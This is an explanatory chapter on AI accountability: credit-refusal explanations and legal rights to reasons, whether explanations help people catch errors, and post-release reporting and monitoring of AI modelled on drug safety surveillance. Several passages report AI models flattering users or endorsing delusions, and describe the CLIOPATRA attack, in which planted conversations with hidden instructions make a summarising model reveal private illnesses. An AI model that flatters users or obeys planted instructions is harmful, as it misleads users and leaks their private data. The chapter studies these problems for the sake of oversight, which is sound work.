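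The method resembles one that American rules already allow. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official comments on its lending regulation, suggests choosing the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for people at or just above the pass mark. Lenders may use other methods that give substantially similar results.

But the CFPB's suggestion works only if each factor has its own points, as in a published points table. In a neural network, the effect of one factor depends on the others. The four increases in the table add up to 18, but changing all four together might raise her score by only 12, to 64. There is no single correct way to divide those 12 points among the factors, so two reasonable methods could produce different reasons.

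Before launch, the bank tests its method on 1,000 past refusals. When it changes the two factors named first for each applicant, 620 applicants pass. When it changes two other factors at random, 180 pass. This is encouraging, but the software chose the factors by making the same kind of change, so the method was likely to do well on this test.

The bank therefore also plants an influence by training a copy of the model to deduct 15 points from applications that arrive through a broker. It finds 400 people whom the copy refuses only because of this deduction. The software lists the broker as a reason in 340 of these cases and misses it in 60. Brokers often approach several lenders at once, which leads to many credit inquiries, and the copy had partly learned to recognise brokered applications by those inquiries. So for this kind of influence, the method gives an incomplete list of reasons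 about 15% of the time. A reviewer can decide before launch whether that rate is acceptable.

None of this work can show whether the reasons in this applicant's letter are right. The bank must notify her of its decision within 30 days of her completed application. According to the CFPB, the reasons must accurately describe factors the system scored, and the bank may not leave out any principal reason. The bank does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, and the CFPB considers a list of more than four reasons unlikely to help her.

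The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* provides sample letters. A lender may not simply tick the closest reason on the form. If it counts only references from banks, for instance, it must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The sample letters also tell applicants that they have 60 days to request a free copy of the credit agency's report to the lender and may dispute any errors in it.

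The applicant requests her report and finds a car loan that she has already repaid. The agency corrects the record, which reduces her debt payments to 30% of her income. When the bank runs the same version of the model on the corrected file, she scores 61 and gets the loan. The result supports the reason in the letter, since correcting that factor alone reversed the decision. If she had still scored 52, the bank would have learned that the factor it named in the letter made no difference. It could not have made this check if it had deleted the old version of the model or failed to record her original data.

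### The current rights to reasons

The American rules in this example are still in force, although the CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance on them. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific reasons. It revoked this circular on 12 May 2025, along with another on the use of the sample letters, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. But the duty to give accurate reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, and the official comments still require lenders to give the actual reasons for a refusal, even if an applicant might not see their relevance.

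The CFPB amended the same regulation in 2026. None of the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns refusal letters. However, from 21 July the amendment removed the "effects test", which had allowed challenges to a neutral-looking lending practice if it had worse results for a protected group. Borrowers who discover such a pattern now have fewer ways to act on it.

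An applicant's rights also depend on where the lender got its data. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history. If the record came from a credit reporting agency, the applicant can obtain the report and dispute it. Under the CFPB's sample letters, an applicant whose data came from another outside source has only the right to ask in writing what kind of information it was.

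Colorado will require more from 1 January 2027, when banks must disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman (2026) in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

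Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the regulation contained no right to an explanation of a specific decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), however, the Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of both the mechanism and its result.

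The case began when a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified in the judgment as CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the refusal.

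An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of other scores produced by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the answer. The Court of Justice required only that the agency explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. Telling her how much different data would have changed the result might be enough.

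The American applicant's letter might say only "debt payments in relation to income". The explanation suggested by the Court would add that the bank would have approved her if those payments had been 30% of her income instead of 45%, which gives her something to aim for or dispute. But many different changes could get an applicant approved, and the bank can choose which one to mention. Its explanation can be true and still leave out a factor it would rather not discuss.

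The words "actually applied" make faithfulness part of the legal duty, so a plausible account of some other calculation would not be enough. CK could not have told from a well-written explanation alone that it described the wrong calculation. She noticed the problem only because the agency's score contradicted the refusal.

The judgment offers a partial remedy. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. National law may not set a general rule against access to trade secrets. An authority that holds the formula can also check the explanation against it, but this takes time. An Austrian court found against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, and CK was still trying to enforce that decision when the Court of Justice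 ruled in February 2025.

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. But if a loan officer actually weighs the score against other evidence, the right may not apply.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more of these cases. It gives people the right to ask whoever uses a listed high-risk system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, but it must be based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

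| | US refusal letter | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | The lender | The company that controls the processing, such as a credit agency | The organisation using the system |
| Decisions covered | Credit refusals by any method | Fully automated decisions with significant effects | Significant decisions based on a listed high-risk system |
| What the person receives | The principal reasons | The procedure and principles actually applied | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

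On a plain reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept that date as the Act's general starting date and postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, which do not include Article 86. For credit assessment, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027.

A bank could still argue that it owes nobody an Article 86 explanation yet, because the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems in use before the new date unless their design later changes significantly. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and that lawmakers could have postponed it by name. Until a court or the European Commission settles this, applicants would be wiser to rely on the GDPR where they can.

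### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Lawmakers often hope that explanations will also help staff notice when a system is wrong. Faithfulness tests cannot show whether explanations do this, because the tests involve no users. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes tests that use only a formal measure, tests in which ordinary people do a simplified task, and tests in which the intended users do the real one. The last kind gives the best evidence of practical value and costs the most.

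The simplified tests have produced discouraging results. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Seeing how a simple model worked helped people predict its output, but it didn't help them decide when to follow the model, and it made them worse at noticing large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded people.

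Language models can also explain wrong answers fluently enough that people accept them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people questions to answer with a model's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

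Trained professionals can be misled too. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced it. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. With heat maps, which could have alerted them to the bias, the drop was 9.1 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

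Average accuracy can rise despite this kind of harm. Suppose a model gives loan officers the right advice in 90 cases out of 100. Without explanations, they accept 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, so they decide 72 + 6 = 78 cases correctly. With explanations, they accept 90% and 60%, so they decide 81 + 4 = 85 cases correctly. Overall accuracy has improved, but the officers catch only four of the model's ten errors instead of six. A bank that introduced explanations to catch more errors would wrongly report success if it measured only overall accuracy.

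Banks that validate their models thoroughly may still have reason to give staff explanations, because an explanation can reduce overreliance when it makes the advice easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked 731 people to solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced blind acceptance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much quicker to verify. They made little difference when checking the explanation took as much work as solving the maze. People were also less likely to accept wrong advice when a correct answer earned them more money.

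An applicant can check an explanation more easily than the clinicians could check their heat maps. She knows whether she has repaid her car loan, so she can quickly check a reason that mentions her debts, and she has a strong incentive to do so. The experiments on misplaced trust are therefore a weak argument against giving reasons to applicants, but a stronger one against relying on explanations to keep a loan officer alert, since the officer may have forty files to finish by evening and no independent knowledge of the applicant.

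The officer's workload, pay and accountability all affect how carefully they check, and a laboratory can only imitate these. The diagnosis study tested real clinicians on fictional patients, so nobody's treatment depended on the answers. In a field experiment at a fashion retailer, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) found that staff allocating stock to shops overruled an algorithm they could understand more often than one they could not, partly because they were too confident about correcting it. Most laboratory studies found the opposite problem, that people accept an algorithm's advice too often, but the overruling at the retailer also led to worse decisions.

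A bank can test before launch whether explanations help its own officers catch errors, but it will need to repeat the test once they are used to the system. It could add invented applications with known errors to their ordinary work, show explanations with half of the invented applications, and count how many errors the officers catch in each half.

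## Collecting evidence after release: volunteered reports and direct monitoring

A bank can add invented applications to its loan officers' work to learn how they handle errors, but this tests only the errors the bank anticipated. To discover other problems after launch, it can wait for applicants and staff to report them or examine records of the system's use. Drug regulators do both, but they began with volunteered reports and, after half a century, know the weaknesses of such reports well. A reporting system for AI is likely to share most of those weaknesses.

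### From a patient to a drug database

A spontaneous report is a report of a suspected harm from outside any planned study. For example, a woman's skin might turn yellow two weeks after she starts a new blood pressure drug, leading her doctor to suspect liver damage, stop the drug and send a report. In the United States, reporting drug reactions is voluntary for doctors and patients, but manufacturers must by law pass on the reports they receive. Some European countries also require doctors to report.

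A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and an adverse event. A patient counts as identifiable if some detail, such as an age or initials, shows that the patient exists. The doctor doesn't have to name the patient or prove that the drug caused the damage. Regulators keep the minimum low because they prefer a weak report to none and can ask for more later. A good report also includes the dose, the dates, the batch number, any other medicines and what happened after the patient stopped taking the drug.

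Staff at the regulator or the company then translate the reporter's words into standard terms from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. If a patient writes that she felt queasy, the coder picks "Feeling queasy", which comes under "Nausea" and, several levels up, under "Gastrointestinal disorders". Analysts can then count her report together with others that used different words. Coding involves judgement, so one coder might record yellow skin as "Jaundice" and another as "Drug-induced liver injury", and a search for only one of these terms would miss the other report.

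The same case is often reported more than once. A doctor may write to both the regulator and the manufacturer, which then sends its own report, and the patient may send a third. Database staff use software to look for reports with the same age, sex, drug, reaction and dates, and they link those that seem to describe one case. If they miss the duplicates, one patient's liver damage is counted three times, but if they match too loosely, they merge two patients into one. Removing names protects patients but makes duplicates harder to identify.

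The report may end up in several databases. Mukhopadhyay and Markatou (2025), in *SurVigilance*, compare how much of each one the public can see.

| Database | Who runs it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| FAERS | The FDA | Individual reports without names, and downloads of the whole database |
| EudraVigilance | The European Medicines Agency | Data on a public website, through an older system that makes extraction difficult |
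| VigiBase | The World Health Organization's monitoring programme | Total counts only, from more than 30 million reports since 1968 |

The FDA is now replacing FAERS with a single Adverse Event Monitoring System, which will also hold reports on vaccines, medical devices, food, cosmetics and veterinary medicines. AI regulators could avoid such a merger by consolidating reporting schemes as they emerge, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends. The report warns that separate schemes could make people tired of reporting.

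### What a count of reports leaves out

A database of reports has no denominator because it omits people who took the drug without trouble. Suppose regulators receive 200 reports of liver damage for one drug and 50 for another. If 2 million people took the first drug and 100,000 took the second, the second has five times as many reports per patient. Sales figures can provide a rough denominator, but the number of reports is also a poor measure of the number of cases.

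Most adverse drug reactions go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies that compared the reports regulators received with the cases researchers found by searching systematically. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. At the median rate, 60 reports would represent 1,000 cases, but at the ends of that range they would represent about 330 or 3,000. Regulators therefore can't estimate the number of cases by multiplying reports by a standard factor. Serious reactions were only a little less likely to go unreported, with a median of 85% in studies of particular drugs and serious harms.

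Later reviews have mostly examined why health professionals don't report. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) found that the most common reasons included a lack of time or interest and a belief that only severe reactions need reporting. A legal duty to report doesn't solve the problem. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions.

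Publicity can make reports rise much faster than harm. In 2007, the manufacturer of a thyroid medicine sold in New Zealand changed the tablets' inactive ingredients and appearance, but not the active ingredient. Faasse, Cundy and Petrie (2009), in *Thyroxine*, report that the authorities had received 14 reports about the medicine in 30 years, then more than 1,400 in 18 months of heavy media coverage. The annual reporting rate rose about 2,000-fold. Some patients may have had real difficulty with the new tablets, but the harm is unlikely to have risen nearly as much. Complaints about a chatbot could rise just as steeply after a front-page story.

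### Searching health records directly

In active surveillance, an authority searches health records for a harm instead of waiting for someone to report it. The FDA does this through its Sentinel system, which grew out of a 2007 law and uses the records of American insurers and healthcare organisations. Each organisation keeps its records on its own computers but converts them to a common format. The FDA sends every organisation the same program, and they run it and return only the totals. These show how many patients took a drug, for how long, and how many later received a certain diagnosis.

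The blood thinner dabigatran illustrates what direct monitoring adds. After approving it in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding, more than for warfarin, the older drug it was meant to replace. But doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding and had little reason to report it. *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013) used a pilot version of Sentinel to compare patients newly taking each drug and found that serious bleeding was less common with dabigatran.

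That comparison didn't adjust for differences in the patients' ages and illnesses. A later FDA study of more than 134,000 older patients did, and found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more in the stomach and gut. Health records show how many patients took each drug, but analysts still have to adjust for differences between the groups.

As in the rofecoxib study, regulators using Sentinel also have to know which harm to look for, and the records contain only what a doctor noticed and coded. A patient's slight confusion would not appear if the patient never mentioned it. Regulators therefore still need volunteered reports to learn of harms they did not expect, and can then use Sentinel to estimate how common those harms are.

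### News catalogues and reports about one system

The best-known public collections of AI failures are catalogues of news reports. The AI Incident Database publishes incidents that people submit, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses machine learning to find incidents in news reports worldwide. Balendran and colleagues reported 10,196 AI incidents and hazards since 2014. Such counts depend heavily on what journalists choose to cover.

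Such catalogues can show lawmakers what kinds of harm have occurred and in which industries, but they reveal little about how any one system behaves. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an entry about New Orleans police using banned facial recognition software. The entry concerns the decision to use the software, not a particular error it made. And if a bank's model starts refusing self-employed applicants, newspapers are unlikely to report any single refusal.

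Dai and colleagues propose collecting reports about one named system from the people it affects. They knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Their proposal has three parts:

1. People who use the system, or whom it affects, report specific experiences that they think were harmful.
2. The organisation running the scheme combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves.
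3. When the combined reports meet a condition, the organisation acts.

Suppose a nonprofit runs such a scheme for the bank's loan model. One report from a refused shopkeeper proves little, but if reports from self-employed people accumulate after the June update, the nonprofit has grounds to demand the bank's refusal rates. It would need those rates to tell whether the model is refusing self-employed people more often, because they might just be more likely to complain.

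The second and third parts distinguish the scheme from an ordinary complaints service. The CFPB passes each consumer's complaint to the bank or lender, which must respond, so the process focuses on settling individual cases. Academics who analysed the complaints together found worrying trends. American vaccine reports also became more informative when researchers combined them. Doctors first noticed individual cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and analysis of the reports later helped show that the risk was mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have confirmed this sooner.

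Social media sometimes serves the same purpose by accident. In April 2025, users' posts helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. At about the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, but their posts drew no comparable response. Dai and colleagues suspect that this was partly because Reddit presents individual stories, while likes and reposts on Twitter show how many people share a complaint. They acknowledge that the delusions were also harder to fix, since OpenAI could not simply restore an earlier version. In either case, a fault that affects few people and makes a dull post could go unnoticed.

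Choosing who should run a reporting scheme is difficult. A developer knows when its model changed and can fix it, but it can also ignore reports or keep them private. A hospital that buys an AI note-taking tool can collect its doctors' corrections and press the supplier for changes. An independent group can publish what it finds or go to court, but it often depends on temporary grants. Independent projects can also disappear, as did UberCheats, a browser extension that helped drivers check their pay.

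Organised groups may also flood a scheme with false complaints. More basically, people can report only harms they recognise. An applicant who believes a wrong refusal was correct will not complain, and a chatbot user may be pleased with an answer that harms them.

### Analysing conversations without reading them

A chatbot's conversation records are the nearest equivalent to the health records in Sentinel, and the developer usually holds them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic studies its own without having staff read them:

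1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar answers and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts.
3. Another model writes a title and short summary for each group.
4. A model checks the summaries and removes any that contain private information.

Clio categorized nearly 20,000 invented conversations, whose subjects the researchers knew, with 94% accuracy. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a large developer could probably afford to do it often.

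Clio can find problems that no user would report. In one case, it found many accounts asking for search keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were part of a spam operation, and the company removed them. Clio also showed that the company's automatic safety filters often missed requests to translate sexually explicit text.

For this safety work, Anthropic turns off some privacy protections. It drops the minimum group size and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. A user the company has told about "privacy-preserving" analysis might not expect this.

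Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for finding rare events. A failure that happens once in a million conversations would appear about once in a sample of a million, and Clio would then remove it because it falls below the minimum group size. They also warn that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent.

Other developers use similar safeguards. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, a 2026 Microsoft study of Bing Copilot conversations, automatic filters removed details such as phone numbers and email addresses before the researchers received the data. They analysed only the labels and measurements that software had extracted from each conversation, and published only figures that combined more than 200 users.

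### Harms that users rate highly

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that complaints are not enough. The study used Clio to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. In some conversations, Claude endorsed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

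The most common severe problem, a strong potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, so a developer that relied on ratings would have counted them as successes.

The study mainly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. Some transcripts did, such as those in which users returned to say they regretted sending a message Claude had written. Sharma and colleagues also found that the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether Claude's behaviour had changed or different people had started leaving ratings, an ambiguity also found in volunteered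 data about drugs.

A single study also goes out of date. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), the ten most common tasks made up 24% of use on Claude.ai in November and 19% in February. A set of test conversations that matched real use in November would have matched it less well three months later. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) introduces a survey of users to learn about effects that conversations do not reveal.

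### Letting outsiders choose the questions

Even when a company studies its product carefully, it chooses which questions to investigate. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups investigate their own questions. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how research teams at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation group METR each used Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team found that more than half of the conversations it studied involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves.

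The arrangement resembles Sentinel because outside researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran the analysis on its own computers and released only totals. But the FDA acts under a law and draws on many organisations, whereas Anthropic chose its partners, paid for the analysis and decided what data to release. The contracts let the researchers publish unwelcome findings, and Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, accuracy, confidential business information and details that might help people break its rules.

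Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study, mainly where a summary explained how users had got around the company's safeguards. There is good reason not to publish such instructions, but a regulator checking the safeguards would need them. The studies also left out business customers and developers who build Claude into their own products, so they would not have covered conversations with a bank's lending assistant built on Claude, for example.

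The outside researchers also had trouble wording their questions. If a question asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, the model will report a fault in every one, however trivial. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to allow the answer "nothing notable" and warns against drawing conclusions about harm from questions that don't offer it. Such mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Anthropic discarded all the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it suspected the wording had made them misleading.

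### How private are the summaries?

Before releasing the results, Anthropic had privacy specialists at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from them. The specialists could not identify anyone, although they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a stronger attack on their own copy of Clio. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and tries to learn their illness by planting conversations that mention the same details and contain hidden instructions. Clio groups these with the person's real conversation, and the instructions tell the summarising model to reveal the illness. In tests on invented medical conversations, the attack recovered the illness in up to 65% of cases, and its high-confidence answers were almost always right.

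Anthropic considers such planting impractical because the company reveals a study's dates only afterwards and picks conversations at random. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, might learn a study's details in advance, and that the Imperial audit did not consider this.

Random selection offers considerable protection. Suppose a study samples 250,000 of 250 million conversations, or 1 in 1,000. An attacker who needs 49 planted conversations in the sample would have to submit about 49,000, and the target's own conversation would still have only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being included. The attacker's odds would be much better if the study covered a narrow subject, such as one rare disease, because the study might then include most of the relevant conversations.

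For studies like that, Annamalai and colleagues have a strong case for formal privacy protection, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's conversation can affect the published result. Some systems already offer it, but Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to apply to Clio because Clio produces detailed written descriptions.

### What a developer must build before release

Reports and usage records will be of little use unless the developer has prepared for them. Suppose an accountant notices and reports in October that a bank has been refusing many of her self-employed clients since June. The bank's decisions before launch determine whether anyone can investigate.

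The bank's logs must identify the model version and settings behind each decision, which is harder when several companies are involved. Stein and Dunlop point out that information about an AI system in use is divided among the company hosting the model, the company that builds a product on it, the users and the people affected. If the hosting company updates the model without telling the bank, the bank's records may list the wrong version for every refusal after that date. Each output therefore has to include the version identifier.

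The bank must also keep more than the data the model received. Balendran and colleagues note that automatic logs often leave out the context of an error, such as how staff were using the system. For a loan, that might include whether the officer read the file or just accepted the score. For a chatbot, a record of a single reply may not be enough, because some harms develop over weeks of conversation.

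The reporting channel must be open to the people likely to notice a problem. A loan applicant or her accountant can't use a button on the loan officer's screen. Applicants won't know the model's version, so the form should ask for the date and a reference number, which the bank can match to its records. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend considering confidential reports, as in American aviation, where NASA collects them on behalf of the aviation regulator. Bank staff might otherwise hesitate to report problems with their employer's system.

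Finally, someone outside the bank needs a way to check its answer. The bank could let a regulator's staff examine selected files under supervision, or run the regulator's program on its own records and return the totals, as American insurers do for Sentinel. The second method exposes less personal data, but it works only if the records are in a consistent format. The regulator also still has to check that the records are complete.

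Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's conversations with AI would limit political freedom. They suggest that regulators could instead monitor usage only at businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. That would cover the bank's lending model but not private conversations.

Consent can also ease the conflict between privacy and investigation. When a chatbot user reports a harmful reply, the developer can ask permission to keep that conversation in full and share it with an investigator, while deleting other conversations on its usual schedule. This would not help with harms that people recognise only months later or never. For these, the developer has to decide before launch which records to keep longer and who may see them, because an investigator can't recover a deleted conversation.

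## Detecting a signal in a database of reports

A regulator with millions of reports cannot investigate each one, so its analysts look for pairs of a product and a harm that are reported together more often than expected from the rest of the database. Statisticians call this excess disproportionality. An AI regulator could apply the same method to reports about models, but it would first have to decide what counts as one product.

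### Four measures of disproportionality

Analysts first sort the reports into four cells. Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern a certain product, and 20 of those mention a certain harm.

| | The harm | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| Other products | c = 500 | d = 98,500 | 99,000 |
| Total | 520 | 99,480 | 100,000 |

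The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) compares the share of the product's reports that mention the harm with the share for all other products:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = 2% ÷ 0.505% ≈ 3.96

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c) ≈ 4.02

The two ratios are close whenever the harm appears in only a small share of reports.

The *information component* (IC) compares the observed number of reports with the number analysts would expect if the product and the harm had nothing to do with each other. The product accounts for 1% of all reports, so it should account for about 1% of the 520 reports of the harm, or 5.2. Analysts usually add 0.5 to both numbers and take the logarithm to base 2:

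IC = log₂[(20 + 0.5) / (5.2 + 0.5)] ≈ 1.85

An IC of zero means that the pair appears as often as expected, and each additional point means a doubling.

The added halves matter when there are few reports. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, give the example of a pair with one report where analysts expected 0.01. The plain ratio is 100, but a single report could easily be a coincidence or a coding error. Adding the halves lowers the ratio to 1.5/0.51, or about 2.94. The same adjustment lowers the ratio for the pair with 20 reports only from 3.85 to 3.60.

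Statisticians call this shrinkage. It means assuming, before looking at a pair's reports, that its ratio is probably around 1, and then adjusting that estimate based on the reports. One report changes the estimate a little, and 20 change it a lot.

The *empirical Bayes geometric mean* (EBGM) also shrinks estimates, but analysts derive the starting assumption from the database itself. In the standard version, they assume that most pairs belong to a group with ratios near 1 and the rest to a group with higher ratios. They fit the size and spread of both groups to all the counts in the database, so the EBGM can't be calculated from a single two-by-two table. Combining the fitted pattern with one pair's own count gives a range of plausible ratios for that pair, and the EBGM is the average of that range on a logarithmic scale. If the fitted pattern matched the assumption behind the added halves,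 the EBGM in the example would be about 3.5.

### Customary thresholds

Each estimate comes with a margin of error. For the ROR, the 95% interval is:

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

In the example, the interval runs from 2.56 to 6.31. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the term 1/a, because the product has only 20 reports of the harm. Another million reports about other products would hardly narrow the interval.

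*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the thresholds analysts most often use. The chi-squared statistic in the table measures how far the four counts are from what chance would produce. Each lower limit is the bottom of a 95% interval, except for the EBGM, which uses a 90% interval.

| Measure | Result in the example | Customary threshold |
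|---|---|---|
| PRR | 3.96, with a chi-squared of about 40 | At least 2, with a chi-squared of at least 4 and at least three reports |
| ROR | 4.02, lower limit 2.56 | Lower limit above 1 and at least three reports |
| IC | 1.85, lower limit about 1.1 | Lower limit above 0 |
| EBGM | About 3.5, lower limit about 2.4 | Lower limit of at least 2 |

The pair passes on every measure. Cutroneo and colleagues call such a result a "signal of disproportionate reporting", which is not yet a signal. Analysts first check whether the product's official information already lists the harm, then read the reports to see whether they are detailed enough and resemble one another. Researchers outside the regulator often cannot do the second check, because the public version of the FDA's database leaves out the written accounts of what happened.

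These thresholds are conventions, and some are stricter than others. Tan and colleagues applied three methods to worldwide reports about opioids and ten harms related to mental health. For codeine, one method flagged all ten harms and the other two flagged six. The difference was largely due to the thresholds. The first method required a lower limit above 1.001, while one of the others required one above 2.

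### How accurate the measures are

To measure accuracy, researchers apply a formula to old reports and compare the pairs it flags with a list of known side effects. Sensitivity is the share of known side effects that the formula flags. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are on the list. Suppose the list contains 100 side effects. A loose threshold might flag 70 of them along with 180 other pairs, giving a sensitivity of 70% and a precision of 28%. A stricter threshold might flag 45 of them and 45 other pairs, which raises precision to 50% but lowers sensitivity to 45%.

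In tests of this kind, performance has depended heavily on the threshold and varied between databases, while the choice of formula has made little difference. Precision has also tended to fall as products age.

The list of known side effects is an imperfect standard for scoring formulas. *A stratification method based on clustering* compares two years of Chinese reports with drug labels, which listed 12,493 of the 37,193 drug-reaction pairs in the reports. But Cutroneo and colleagues point out that some reactions appear in official product information only as a precaution, without evidence that the drug causes them. Scoring against the list penalises a formula for correctly ignoring such a reaction. It also penalises a formula for flagging a real harm that nobody has recognised yet, although finding such harms is the purpose of the system.

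Researchers can avoid this problem by simulating databases in which they know which pairs are linked. *An evaluation of statistical approaches to postmarketing surveillance* did this and found that a likelihood ratio test, which sets its threshold from the data to limit false alarms, did better than the usual measures in almost all the simulations. Real databases also contain duplicate reports and reports prompted by publicity or lawsuits, so the test's advantage may be smaller there.

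Making many comparisons produces more false alarms. If none of the 37,193 pairs in the Chinese data were linked, and each had a 2.5% probability of crossing the threshold by chance, analysts would still have about 930 pairs to investigate. They can reduce these false alarms by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Most researchers do too little about this problem, according to a review of 92 studies that Cutroneo and colleagues cite.

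In *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) searched 20.7 million American reports for drugs linked to osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue, outside the jaw. Of the 432 ingredients they tested, 47 passed all four measures, and 27 of those also passed two further checks for miscoded jaw cases and unreliable reporting. Requiring all four measures to agree helps guard against chance findings, but the measures use the same reports and so share any bias in them.

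### Why a high ratio is not a risk

The 2% in the example is a share of reports, not of users, so a PRR of 4 does not mean that the product makes the harm four times as likely. Cutroneo and colleagues report that disproportionality correlates only weakly to moderately with the relative risks found in proper studies, even for well-established side effects. They advise against using it to rank drugs by safety.

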